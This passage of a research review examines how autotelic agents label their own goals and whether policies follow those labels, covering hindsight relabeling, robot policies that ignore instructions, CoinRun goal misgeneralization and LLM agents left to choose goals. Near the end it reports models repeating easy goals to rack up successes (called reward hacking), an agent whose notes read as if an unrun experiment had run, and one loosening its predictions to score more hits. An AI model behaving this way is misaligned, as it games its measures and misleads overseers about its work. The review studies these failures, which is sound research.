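*SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) applied relabeling with learned values to a language-model agent. The agent trained in a text version of IMAGINE's Playground with 8,470 tasks, 98% of which require doing two things in order, such as "Grow green mouse then grow blue rose". A program lists the goals each episode achieved, so the study doesn't test how accurate a model's labels would be. Over four runs of 400,000 steps for each method, the agent learned in fewer steps with relabeling than without it.

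Relabeled episodes soon made up most of this agent's memory. Nearly all were successes, and many were for simpler goals, because harder goals require simpler ones first. For example, the agent has to grasp water before it can grow a plant. The researchers therefore filled half of each training batch with relabeled data and half with original attempts. In a comparison of sampling strategies, this split didn't noticeably change how fast the agent learned.

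Gaven and colleagues also explain why relabeling fits badly with PPO, a popular training method for language-model agents. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from the version that collected the data. Suppose the agent was trying to grasp a red lion and ended up grasping a blue tree. After relabeling, one version of PPO pulls the policy for "Grasp blue tree" toward the old policy for "Grasp red lion". This makes the agent's behavior under the two labels more alike, when it should differ. They tried keeping only hindsight goals that are steps toward the original one, such as "Go to red lion". The first version of PPO still did worse than without relabeling, and another did about the same.

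### How LMA3 names what it did

LMA3's relabeler, unlike those in the systems above, has no list of goals to choose from. It describes goals the agent reached, regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing, and gives the step at which the agent reached each one. Its prompt calls for "the most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" the player achieved, so the labels reflect a language model's judgment of what is worth mentioning.

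The examples in the prompt show how much freedom this leaves. In one, a player slices a pepper, roasts an onion, fries a carrot, roasts the pepper and walks north into a corridor. Colas and colleagues wrote two sets of sample labels for this transcript. The simple set includes "roast a white onion" and "go to the corridor". The more elaborate set includes "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". The player never touched or examined the keyholder. The game mentioned it when describing the corridor, but the label implies that the player set out to check it.

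Both sets of labels describe the outcome accurately, since the player did learn that the keyholder was empty. But nothing in the player's commands supports the purposes that the elaborate labels suggest. With these examples in its prompt, LMA3 discovered more distinct goals, and more of them were abstract or combined several actions.

The number of goals LMA3 collects therefore depends on the relabeler's wording as well as the agent's skills. Colas and colleagues note that labels with different verbs, such as "grab" and "pick up", can refer to the same behavior. They ran the relabeler at a temperature of 0.9, which makes its wording vary between calls, so one skill can get several labels.

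### How a wrong sequence can displace a right one

LMA3 keeps only the shortest accepted sequence for each label, so it tends to keep wrongly accepted sequences that skip a step. Suppose the stored sequence for "slice a yellow potato" is correct and has four commands: open the drawer, take the knife, take the potato, slice it. In a later episode, the agent opens the drawer and takes the knife and the potato but never slices anything. If the relabeler describes this as slicing a yellow potato and the check accepts it, the three-command sequence replaces the correct one, which can't return because it is longer. Colas and colleagues don't describe any way to remove a stored sequence that later fails.

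One such error is enough to lose a correct sequence. The 61% chance of at least one false acceptance in ten failures probably overstates the risk for any given label, since the relabeler first has to propose the false description. But the damage only accumulates, because more training gives each correct sequence more chances to be lost.

Recording the wrong completion step could have the same effect even when the label is true. One of the sample answers in the relabeler's prompt places "cut a yellow potato" at step 84, but the player only picks up the potato at that step and cuts it at step 85. The system stores the commands up to the completion step, so if it relied on a step like this one, the stored sequence would end just before the cut. A check that only confirmed the goal would miss the error, because the player did cut the potato. Colas and colleagues have both the relabeler and the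 check report a step, and they don't specify which one the system uses.

### Skills without names

A relabeler can also leave things out, as LMA3's results on 69 hand-written test goals show. During training, LMA3 had no access to these goals, which include "fry the red apple" and "open the dishwasher". By the end, most versions of the agent could reach a large share of them on request, but not all.

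The researchers then gave the trained agents an outside relabeler, a program that detects each of the 69 goals without error. The program searched the command sequences already in the agents' memory and labeled those that reached one of the goals. The agents' average score rose to 0.98, even though they took no further actions. They had already done nearly everything on the list but had stored some of it under other descriptions. A sequence stored as "waste food", for example, might also include frying an apple.

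Colas and colleagues conclude that the relabeler sometimes missed these goals and described other behavior instead. The same pattern would appear if falsely accepted sequences had replaced correct ones, because the right commands could remain under a different label. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a list of an agent's goal labels can leave out things the agent can do, even when the labels are accurate.

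The 0.98 doesn't show that writing its own goals helped the agent. A version that never wrote new goals and only drew targets from its earlier labels also reached 0.98. The test goals are mostly short tasks like picking up, cutting or cooking one item, and an agent that tries commands for 10,000 episodes is likely to come across them anyway.

When the relabeler doesn't mention a goal, LMA3 leaves it unrecorded, while IMAGINE counts it as a failure. IMAGINE could do this because its simulated partner normally leaves nothing out. A person would mention only a few of the goals. If a partner described "grasp red cat" in only 40% of the episodes where the agent had grasped a red cat, the other 60% would enter the training data as failures. A check that learned these frequencies exactly would output 0.4 for a perfect success and reject it, because the output for some object must exceed 0.5 for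 the goal to be accepted. Training on a balanced mix of successes and failures would soften the effect, but "not achieved" would still partly mean that the partner didn't think the goal was worth mentioning.

### When every label is true

Teodorescu and colleagues used ScienceWorld to test whether it is best for a relabeler to report everything that happened. In the selective condition, a program relabeled each episode using a list of 14 goals that the researchers cared about, most of them steps toward freezing or boiling water. In the exhaustive condition, it reported every goal the agent had reached. A goal in this study is a phrase from the game's description of the room, so every change to an object creates new goals, including ones that describe containers nested inside one another.

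| Condition | Score on the 14 goals |
|---|---|
| Selective relabeling | 71.89 |
| Exhaustive relabeling | 0.00 |
| No relabeling | 4.18 |
| Selective relabeling, with 100 impossible goals added as targets | 67.71 |

The exhaustive agent collected about 50,000 goals. All of its labels were true, because the program matched the words exactly, but labels for the 14 goals it was scored on were too rare in its memory. To choose what to practice from memory, the agent first draws a goal at random, with equal probability for each, so only about one draw in 3,600 would land on one of those 14. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers stopped the exhaustive runs halfway through, at 400,000 steps. The score of zero also doesn't show that the agent learned nothing about the other goals, since it wasn't scored on them.

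The last row of the table shows an agent that was given its targets instead of choosing them from its own discoveries. The targets mixed the 14 goals with 100 phrases like "a substance called" followed by a made-up word, so about 88% of them were unreachable. Its score did not differ significantly from the selective agent's. The agent's targets mattered little as long as it did varied things and received useful descriptions afterward. An observer reading this agent's log would have learned almost nothing from the targets about what it was becoming able to do, and much more from the hindsight labels.

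### How accurate are labels written by models?

In ScienceWorld and Playground, programs write the labels, so they are accurate by design. Open-ended agents can't rely on such programs. Sumers and colleagues tested labels written by a vision-language model instead. Their agent moves through a simulated 3D house and can already lift things, but it doesn't know the names of ten particular objects. It first carried out about 10,000 episodes with the instruction "Lift an object". Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, then labeled each episode by answering the question "What is this object?" about its last image. The agent learned by imitating its own episodes, paired with these labels.

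| Labels from | Labels containing the right name | Success when asked for a specific object |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 100% | 97.9% |
| Flamingo, with no examples | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Flamingo, with 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% |

Giving Flamingo examples made its labels more accurate, but the agent trained on those labels performed worse. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong labels usually named none of the ten objects. For instance, it labeled the racket a "ping pong paddle", which counts as an error here although many readers would accept it. Such labels did little harm because no test instruction mentioned a paddle. With examples, Flamingo learned the ten names and picked one of them when it was uncertain. Some episodes with other objects were therefore labeled "Lift a car", and the agent learned to lift the wrong thing when asked for a car.

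Precision, the share of correct labels among those that name one of the ten objects, matters most here. Discarding the half of the labels in which Flamingo had the least confidence raised success from 52.9% to 78.6% with the 32 examples, but only from 64.4% to 66.1% without them. In a regression over 40 combinations of object and label set, precision had about nine times the effect of overall accuracy. Irrelevant labels may do more harm to an agent that practices its own labels, because "ping pong paddle" could become a goal in its own right.

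Another experiment shows how little these labels depend on what the agent was trying to do. Sumers and colleagues took one set of episodes, in which the agent had not been trying to lift objects by name or by color, and relabeled it twice, once by asking what the object was and once by asking its color. One agent learned to lift objects by name, with 83.0% success, and the other learned to lift them by color, with 80.6%.

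The agent also learns the relabeler's interpretation of a word. When the researchers asked Flamingo whether an object was food or a toy, it often called the bananas and carrots toys, or both food and toys, because the simulated food looked like toy food. These labels were reasonable descriptions of the images, but the researchers meant something else by "food", so an agent trained on the labels succeeded only 60.8% of the time. With a few examples of each category in the prompt, success rose to around 85%.

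Language models that relabel text have an easier job. Li and colleagues checked 200 of their relabeled ALFWorld episodes by hand and found 90% correct, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The same large model solved only 34% of the tasks in familiar rooms when it acted itself. This supports their argument that recognizing what an agent has achieved is easier than achieving it.

In one of the 20 errors, the agent picks up a tomato, goes to the fridge and cools the tomato with it. The relabeler wrote "put a cool tomato in fridge", but the agent was still holding the tomato. An agent that imitates this episode learns to stop before completing the labeled goal. The label is easy to believe because cooling something with a fridge normally means putting it inside.

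Accurate labels can still be unbalanced. An agent often places one object by accident or as a step toward placing two, so the relabeled set contained about twice as many episodes of placing one object as of placing two. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the set. The trained agent succeeded every time at placing one object, but only 55% of the time at examining one under a lamp. To correct the imbalance, the method replays an episode more often when it has many relevant actions and few others. With $n$ relevant actions out of $T$, the weight is $(n/T)^{0.8}\cdot n$. An episode with five relevant actions out of ten gets a weight of 2.9, about the same as a three-step episode in which every action is relevant.

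Li and colleagues also found that agents did better when every goal they had reached was relabeled, including those reached on the way to a success, than when only the final outcomes of failed episodes were. With 800 demonstrations, the agent solved 83.6% of tasks in new rooms under the fuller scheme and 67.9% under the narrower one. The relabeler in ALFWorld chose from six kinds of task that the researchers had listed in its prompt, so "every goal" meant every goal on a short list of relevant ones. This makes the fuller scheme similar to the selective condition in ScienceWorld, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

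The method would need changes to work without such a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in open-ended settings, the goals an agent reaches by accident might be of little use, or even malicious. They suggest comparing each accidental goal with the user's instruction to judge its value, and filtering out harmful ones. An autotelic agent has no user instruction to compare against. The comparison could use the goals the agent had written for itself, but many of those could be earlier hindsight labels.

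## Does the policy use the label, and does it pursue the same thing in new situations?

Even if the success check is always right and every label in the agent's memory is true, the policy's behavior can fail to match its labels. The policy may choose actions without using the label. Or it may respond to the label but pursue something that only accompanied the goal during training, such as the place where the goal object always stood.

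### When the scene gives the goal away

Du and colleagues trained two versions of the ELLM agent in Crafter. One received the suggested goals as part of its input, as a vector computed from the whole list, and the other did not. Both earned rewards for the same goals and explored about equally well. Du and colleagues suggest that the agent that wasn't given the goals might infer them from context alone.

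The way ELLM produces its goals makes this plausible. Its suggestions depend on a caption of the scene, and the policy receives a vector computed from the same caption. When a tree is nearby, the model tends to suggest "chop tree", and an agent that has earned rewards for chopping trees learns to chop any tree it meets. The suggestion therefore adds little to what the agent already observes. ELLM also removes goals the agent has already reached in the current episode. The scene doesn't show which goals those are, but the agent's inventory reveals some of them.

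*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. A policy that receives no instruction can only learn the average behavior over all the goals that might apply:

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{\kappa} p(a\mid o,\kappa)\,p(\kappa\mid o)$$

$o$ is what the robot observes, $a$ is its action, and $p(\kappa\mid o)$ is the probability that $\kappa$ is the goal given $o$. If one goal is nearly certain, the sum reduces to the actions for that goal, and the instruction adds nothing. If several goals are equally likely, the policy in effect picks one at random. In RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark where each scene belongs to a single task, removing the instruction raised the policy's success rate by about 2.7 percentage points.

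Labels mattered more when Du and colleagues reused their Crafter agents. They trained new agents on seven specific tasks and took half of each new agent's exploratory actions from an old policy. The goal-conditioned version of the old policy, which received each task's subgoals, helped more on average than the version without goals, although it hadn't mastered every subgoal. Two of the tasks were included to test the value of labels. "Deforestation" requires chopping four trees in a row, and "Gardening" requires collecting water and then chopping grass. Because of ELLM's once-per-episode rule, its agents had little reason to practice chopping tree after tree, and nothing in the scene would prompt them to do it.

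The results varied widely between tasks and runs, but a policy that ignored its labels could not have benefited from a list of subgoals. So the agents had probably learned to use their labels to some extent, even though their exploration scores didn't show it.

A policy can also depend on its label in an unhelpful way. In the simulated house, the goal-conditioned agents consistently performed worse when training switched from suggested goals to the real tidying task. Du and colleagues suspect this happened because ELLM encodes all the suggested goals as one string. If a single goal changes, the vector for the whole list changes, and the agent has to relearn what the vector means.

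### Swapping the label

To find out whether a policy uses its label, an experimenter can start it twice from the same state, change only the label, and compare the behavior. In a kitchen, the first label might be "put the knife in the drawer" and the second "put the cup in the sink". A policy $\pi$ that ignores its label satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s,g')$$

for every state $s$ and every pair of labels $g$ and $g'$. It will put the knife in the drawer both times, or do whatever else it usually does there.

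The new goal has to be achievable in the scene, and the experimenter should record how often the agent does the new task and how often it does the old one. If the agent fails to put the cup in the sink, it may have dropped the cup, which shows a lack of skill, or it may have gone back to the old task and put the knife away. Acting differently under the two labels isn't enough to show that the agent follows them, because an unfamiliar sentence can change what a policy does without making it pursue the new goal.

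LMA3's dictionary easily passes the label-swap test, but it would fail if someone moved the knife. The test therefore shows whether a policy uses its label in a given situation, but not whether it would pursue the same goal in a different one.

### Robots that carry out the old instruction

Since 2025, researchers have run many versions of this test on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. People write the instructions in these experiments, but the policy receives them the way a goal-conditioned policy receives a goal label.

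Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested policies in scenes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policies had trained on particular tasks in each scene. The researchers kept the layouts and wrote 50 new tasks that could be done in them, some involving objects that had previously only been part of the background. They counted how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the task it had trained on instead.

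| Policy | Standard tasks, with instruction | Standard tasks, no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When the researchers asked for a different task, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the old task in most trials and the new one almost never. π0.5 was the best of the three policies, but it still completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. From the first column alone, all three would seem to follow instructions almost perfectly.

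Without an instruction, π0 completed only 18.5% of the standard tasks, which makes it look fairly dependent on language. With a new instruction, though, it still completed the old task 45% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but an empty instruction is probably so unusual for π0 that it also disrupts the movement. Testing a policy only by deleting the instruction could therefore underestimate how much it relies on the scene.

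All the tasks in LIBERO-Goal, one of the four standard sets, take place in the same scene. Without an instruction, success rates there were only 3% to 10%, as the formula predicts for a scene that fits many goals. In the other three sets, OpenVLA-OFT completed 83% to 98% of tasks without an instruction.

Other studies found similar behavior. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers replaced the target object in the instruction with another object from the same scene, and the robot still handled the original one in nearly all trials. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), policies that succeeded on over 90% of the standard tasks fell to 0% when researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. *LIBERO-PRO* also reports that policies' outputs stayed the same when the instruction was meaningless text.

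*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something". The π0 policy still succeeded 26.25% of the time, and the paper's method, Residual Affordance Steering, raised this to 62.5%. So the robot became better at guessing the task from the scene, which may be useful when an instruction is garbled but isn't evidence that the robot follows instructions.

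### Do the words have any effect?

The robots do respond to language to some extent. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) compared the movements a policy predicts at each layer of its network under different instructions. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by instructions naming another object in the scene, then instructions naming an object outside it. Yet the policies still preferred the original target. An experimenter who measured only whether the predictions changed would conclude that the policies respond to language, and most strongly to random sentences.

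Fang and colleagues found signs that instructions sometimes steer a policy toward the right object. π0.5's grasps clustered tightly around the object it had trained on when it got the usual instruction, but spread over both that object and the new one when it got a new instruction. Removing the old object from the scene raised the three policies' average success on the new tasks from 20% to 40%. So the policies sometimes had the skill for the new task but went to the familiar object when it was there. They still failed 60% of the time without it, so many failures had some other cause.

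The researchers also tried to amplify the effect of the words. They computed one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerated the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy. With $\omega = 1.5$ and a separately trained policy for the movement without instructions, π0.5's success on new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and it completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. This suggests that the difference between the movements with and without instructions already tended to point toward the new goal but was too small to determine what the robot did.

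The training data explain much of the problem. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) argues that a policy relies on whatever best predicts the demonstrated action, and that the scene's identity predicts that action far better than the text does when each scene has one task. *LangForce* (2026) found that a model with standard training became overconfident in guessing the key nouns of an instruction from the image alone, even in LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't determine them.

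An autotelic agent can have the same problem if it writes its goals by looking at the scene, as ELLM does. Its labels will usually suit the situation and its behavior will often match them, but the policy may have learned to act on the situation alone. In that case, giving the agent a different label in the same situation might not change what it does.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A policy may also have learned to aim for the wrong thing. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level during training. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places.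 The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. Falling into lava would instead be a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a reward shortcut because the reward is correct throughout. In the levels where the coin was moved, an agent that misses it earns nothing.

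The CoinRun agent received no goal label. An observer who watched the training levels and wrote "get the coin" would have been right about the outcome every time, but "run to the right" would have fit just as well. Only the tests with the coin moved show which label describes what the agent was pursuing.

In one variation, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent had two networks, a policy that chose its actions and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. So in place of the coin, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

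A success rate can make an agent seem to pursue the coin when it doesn't, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The researchers thought that the small difference might come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and continued to the right after passing it.

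Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that such an agent doesn't seem to represent the coin internally at all. They had hoped that the agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved its performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after it had already made a mistake. If the network doesn't represent the coin, its internal state can't show that the coin has moved.

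### When a label fits more than one goal

A label doesn't prevent this kind of error, because it can fit several goals in every training episode. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports another experiment, in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow line" would have described every training episode correctly, but the agent had learned something closer to "go to the yellow thing".

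An agent can also learn to pursue a step toward a goal instead of the goal itself. The researchers trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. An observer who had labeled the training behavior "open the chests" would have expected the agent to stop collecting keys once it had enough.

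Policies that receive language can learn similar substitutes. Röder and Eppe trained a simulated robot to accept corrections such as "actually, the green", with corrections in half of the training episodes. They point out that when only two objects lie on the table, handling a correction amounts to switching to the other object. A policy could learn to switch whenever a correction arrives, without learning what "green" means. The robot's behavior would then match the corrected goal every time with two objects, but with three it would have to guess. In their pushing task with three objects, the robot needed millions of steps before it began to do better than a robot that could only handle episodes without corrections.

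Fang and colleagues observed something similar with a real robot arm. They placed three identical cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one with each of the others. When they asked for the left cup, the robot touched it in only 20% of trials, and when they asked for the right cup, in only 30%. The trials don't show whether the robot ignored the position words or learned their meaning poorly from a single demonstration each. Either way, the instruction was a poor predictor of which cup the robot would touch.

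### The same kind of success check with two policies

In IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues compared how well two policy networks follow the same kind of object-based success check. The object-based policy applies one network to each object separately and adds up the results, so what it learns about one object carries over to others. The flat policy takes in the numbers for the whole scene at once. Both receive the goal sentence in the same form.

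| Average success rate | Object-based policy | Flat policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that the partner described during training | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Unseen goals, when the agent could not invent goals | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Unseen goals, when the agent could invent goals | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Inventing goals helped the object-based policy but not the flat one. The success check could give useful feedback about growing a cactus, for example, but only the object-based policy improved with such feedback. The two agents' checks had the same design, but they may have differed somewhat because each agent trained its own while it learned.

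The flat policy also scored low on familiar goals, so part of the gap comes from a general lack of skill. The result therefore isn't a clean example of a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal, like the one in CoinRun. It does show that a success check that can train one policy well won't necessarily work for another. The flat agent could invent the same goals with the word-swap rule, so a list of its goal labels might have looked much like the object-based agent's, although it reached only 15% of the unseen goals.

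### New situations and wide practice

An exploring agent is especially prone to goal misgeneralization because it keeps reaching places and objects it hasn't practiced with. Suppose an agent learns "collect wood" in an area where the trees are always north of its starting point. A policy that simply walks north will pass a correct success check every time. When the agent later writes the same label somewhere else, it walks north and finds no wood. Someone reading the log couldn't have predicted this failure, because all the earlier entries under that label were true.

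However, an autotelic agent usually keeps learning, unlike CoinRun's agent in its test levels. A correct check would reject the failed walks north, and the policy could change. IMAGINE's policy improved this way with plants, but some of its early attempts had succeeded, so it could learn from the reward what to change. If walking north never leads to wood, every attempt gets no reward, and the agent can't learn from the reward which direction is better.

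Wide practice reduces the problem if the training situations separate the goal from its substitute. The agent in the CoinRun follow-up study trained on 100,000 different levels, but all of them had the coin on the right, so more such levels would probably not have helped. In the original experiment, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, even though this gave the agent little incentive to pursue the coin. If a policy that ignores the coin still runs into it in half of those levels, it loses $0.02 \times 0.5$, or 1%, of the possible reward.

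The variation also doesn't have to cover every position. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in new levels. But a small amount of variation isn't always enough. The original researchers also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, varying the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

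For language goals, the equivalent is practice with several labels in the same scene. Fang and colleagues tested four less familiar instructions on the real robot, with ten trials each. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two, even though the main task in each scene still had 20 demonstrations. *CAST* (2025) adds labels to existing recordings. A model proposes other instructions that the robot could have followed at a given moment, and another policy generates the matching actions, so the robot can no longer work out the instruction from the scene.

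An autotelic agent can create some of this variety by inventing goals. In one variant of IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues removed half of the goals the agent would have invented. The agent did about as well on plant-growing goals it hadn't invented as on those it had, and better on both than agents that invented no goals.

Whether the policy learns to use the label also depends on how the agent chooses its goals. LMA3's agent chooses from a long list of labels in a kitchen that always starts in the same state, so many different labels apply to the same situation. ELLM suggests goals that fit the current scene, so its agent gets much less practice at responding differently to different labels in the same situation.

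*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find useful training situations without knowing beforehand which substitute goal the agent might learn. It focuses training on levels with high regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns on a level and the most it could earn there. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved. The method assumes the reward is reliable on these unusual levels, but the paper acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong there. An autotelic agent's own success check may also be least reliable in rare situations, like the Crafter reward model in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*.

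## Do language-model agents do what their self-written goals say?

In ELLM, a language model suggests goals and a separate network plays the game, sometimes without receiving the suggestions. In an agent that consists of a single large language model, the same network writes the goal, chooses the actions and often judges the result. The goal stays in the model's context, so it can influence every step. For example, the sentence "put the knife in the drawer" is part of the model's input when it chooses between opening the drawer and opening the fridge.

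The agent's written goal is only one influence on what it does. The rest of its context also affects its behavior, including its earlier actions, their results and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction. Training has also given the model habits, such as a preference for familiar tasks, that operate whatever the goal is. And a model that judges its own attempt may accept a failure because of the same misunderstanding that caused it.

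Much of the research on language-model agents examines goals set by a user or developer. The results probably apply in part to self-written goals, since both are text in the model's context. But developers train models to prioritize users' instructions over other text, and a goal the model wrote has no clear place in that order.

### A model that sets itself programming exercises

Nachkov and colleagues let an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write its own tasks. The agent can also refine or replace a task that a user supplies, so it may be following its own goal even when a person started the run. Left alone over several runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues report that it solved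 its own tasks very well.

The researchers watched the agent and described what it did, but gave no success rates. The tasks were also easy for it, because similar exercises are common in language models' training text. The agent tended to choose goals it already had the skill to reach. It did worse on vague tasks from users, where it gave up early or didn't explore its files enough to work out what the request meant. Its results with palindrome checkers are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a self-written goal such as "improve this project".

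Gaps in the agent's memory led it to repeat goals. Sometimes it finished a task without recording it, or recorded the result but not the task, and then set itself the same task in the next run. Someone who read the list of goals might conclude that the agent was strongly interested in square numbers, when it had only lost track of its earlier work. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks by encouraging the agent to store the task, the action and the outcome together. Users could also steer it toward more novel tasks, but the agent didn't save their feedback, so the effect soon disappeared.

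The agent also explored the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. A self-written goal like "read and summarize the project files" may come more from a line about curiosity in the developer's prompt than from anything the agent found in its surroundings.

### Naming a potion and then brewing it

A game in which players announce each goal before they act allows a more exact comparison. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a text version of an alchemy game that 175 people had played on a computer. The game has six potions, each requiring two or four ingredients in the right order. On every trial, the player names a potion and then picks ingredients. The game uses a fixed rule to report whether the potion came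 out, so no model has to judge success.

After a practice round, players freely chose a potion in each of 144 trials. They then took a surprise test that covered every potion four times. Each model played the whole game 50 times. The table shows the human averages and how four of the models compared.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the potion they had named | 40% | higher | higher | higher | lower |
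| Success in the surprise test | 64% | nearly perfect | lower | lower | lower |
| Choice of an easy, two-ingredient potion | 61% | similar | more often | more often | more often |
| Choice of the same potion as on the previous trial | 54% | similar | more often | more often | more often |

The first row measures outcome match, the share of trials in which the named potion came out. GPT-5 and Qwen3 beat people on this measure but did worse on the surprise test, which asked for all six potions, because they had repeated goals they already knew how to reach. At the extreme, a player could learn one recipe, name that potion on every remaining trial and almost never fail, yet make only one of the six potions on the surprise test, plus a few by lucky guesses. Molinaro and colleagues call such behavior reward hacking, although nobody had told the models to accumulate successes.

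Goals and outcomes can therefore match often because the agent chooses goals that are easy to achieve. This may also explain some of the good results in Nachkov and colleagues' experiment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often named a potion and then failed to brew it, but this doesn't show that it was pursuing something else, because any player fails a lot before finding a recipe. A random guess at a two-ingredient recipe succeeds one time in 12, and at a four-ingredient recipe one time in 24. Many people searched systematically, trying the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. No model did this as much as people did. Claude did much better in a version with the same rules but acrobatic moves instead of potions, which suggests that it had trouble with the search and not with sticking to the goal it chose.

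The order in which the potions were listed also influenced the models' choice of goal. Most models tended to name the first potion on the list, while Qwen3 preferred later ones. People showed neither tendency. When the models reasoned step by step before choosing, they succeeded more often, but GPT-5 still chose much the same goals. A model may therefore write "I will brew the blue potion" because blue is listed first, and a reader can't tell this from the sentence.

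All of these models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. A run with the newer GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a computer interface, led to the same conclusions. However, the models chose their goals from a menu rather than writing their own.

### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note that became its input for the next. It could save text to memory and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on anything else.

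The goals depended heavily on the model, and knowing which model was running would often have been enough to predict their theme. GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, turned every run into a project with deliverables. Claude Opus 4.1 spent every run on philosophical questions about its own nature. Low randomness settings may explain some of this consistency, though Grok 4, from xAI, ran with its randomness set to zero and still did something different each time.

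Szeider sorted the runs by theme and didn't score how often the agents did what they had announced, but he describes two informative cases. In one, an o3 agent set out to build a knowledge base, studied ant colonies and invented an algorithm in which ants leave a "negative pheromone" to warn others away from a path. It planned an experiment to test whether this would protect an agent from hazards, and wrote the program. The environment couldn't run code, so in the last cycle the agent worked through the program by reasoning. It predicted that the protected agent would fail much less often, found four bugs and planned to fix them. A reader who skimmed its notes could easily think the experiment had been run.

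In the other case, the agent itself compared its intention with its behavior. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. When the cycle began, it instead read a description of itself that it had saved earlier. It explained that it had felt a pull to consult this description first, and that doing so was consistent with its nature. For its next experiment, it predicted only that its first action would be internal, such as using its memory, rather than sending a message. This prediction covers many more actions, so it is more likely to come true even if the agent has learned nothing about itself. An agent that loosens its goals like this after each failure could report more successes without becoming easier to predict.

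Systems that people actually use may give agents much less freedom to choose their goals. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a session in which the agent started working by itself after its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. It selected tasks from built-in routines for inspecting the system and improving itself, and its policy ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. In this system, a label such as "check the logs" records which of the developers' routines the agent started. This is a single case, reported by the developers.

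### An agent that learns which goals it can reach

The agents above don't train on their results. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent that does, and that also learns to predict its own success. The agent uses a small, 248-million-parameter model and plays Little-Zoo, a text game based on IMAGINE's Playground. It selects its goals from 25,000 combinations of an instruction and a scene, which the researchers supplied. About 80% are impossible. For example, "Grow lion" can't succeed in a scene without water, because the agent needs water to grow plants.

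A second copy of the language model estimates the probability $C(g)$ that the agent will reach goal $g$, and updates this estimate as results come in. Comparing the current version of the estimator, $\theta_t$, with an earlier one, $\theta_{t-N}$, gives the agent's learning progress:

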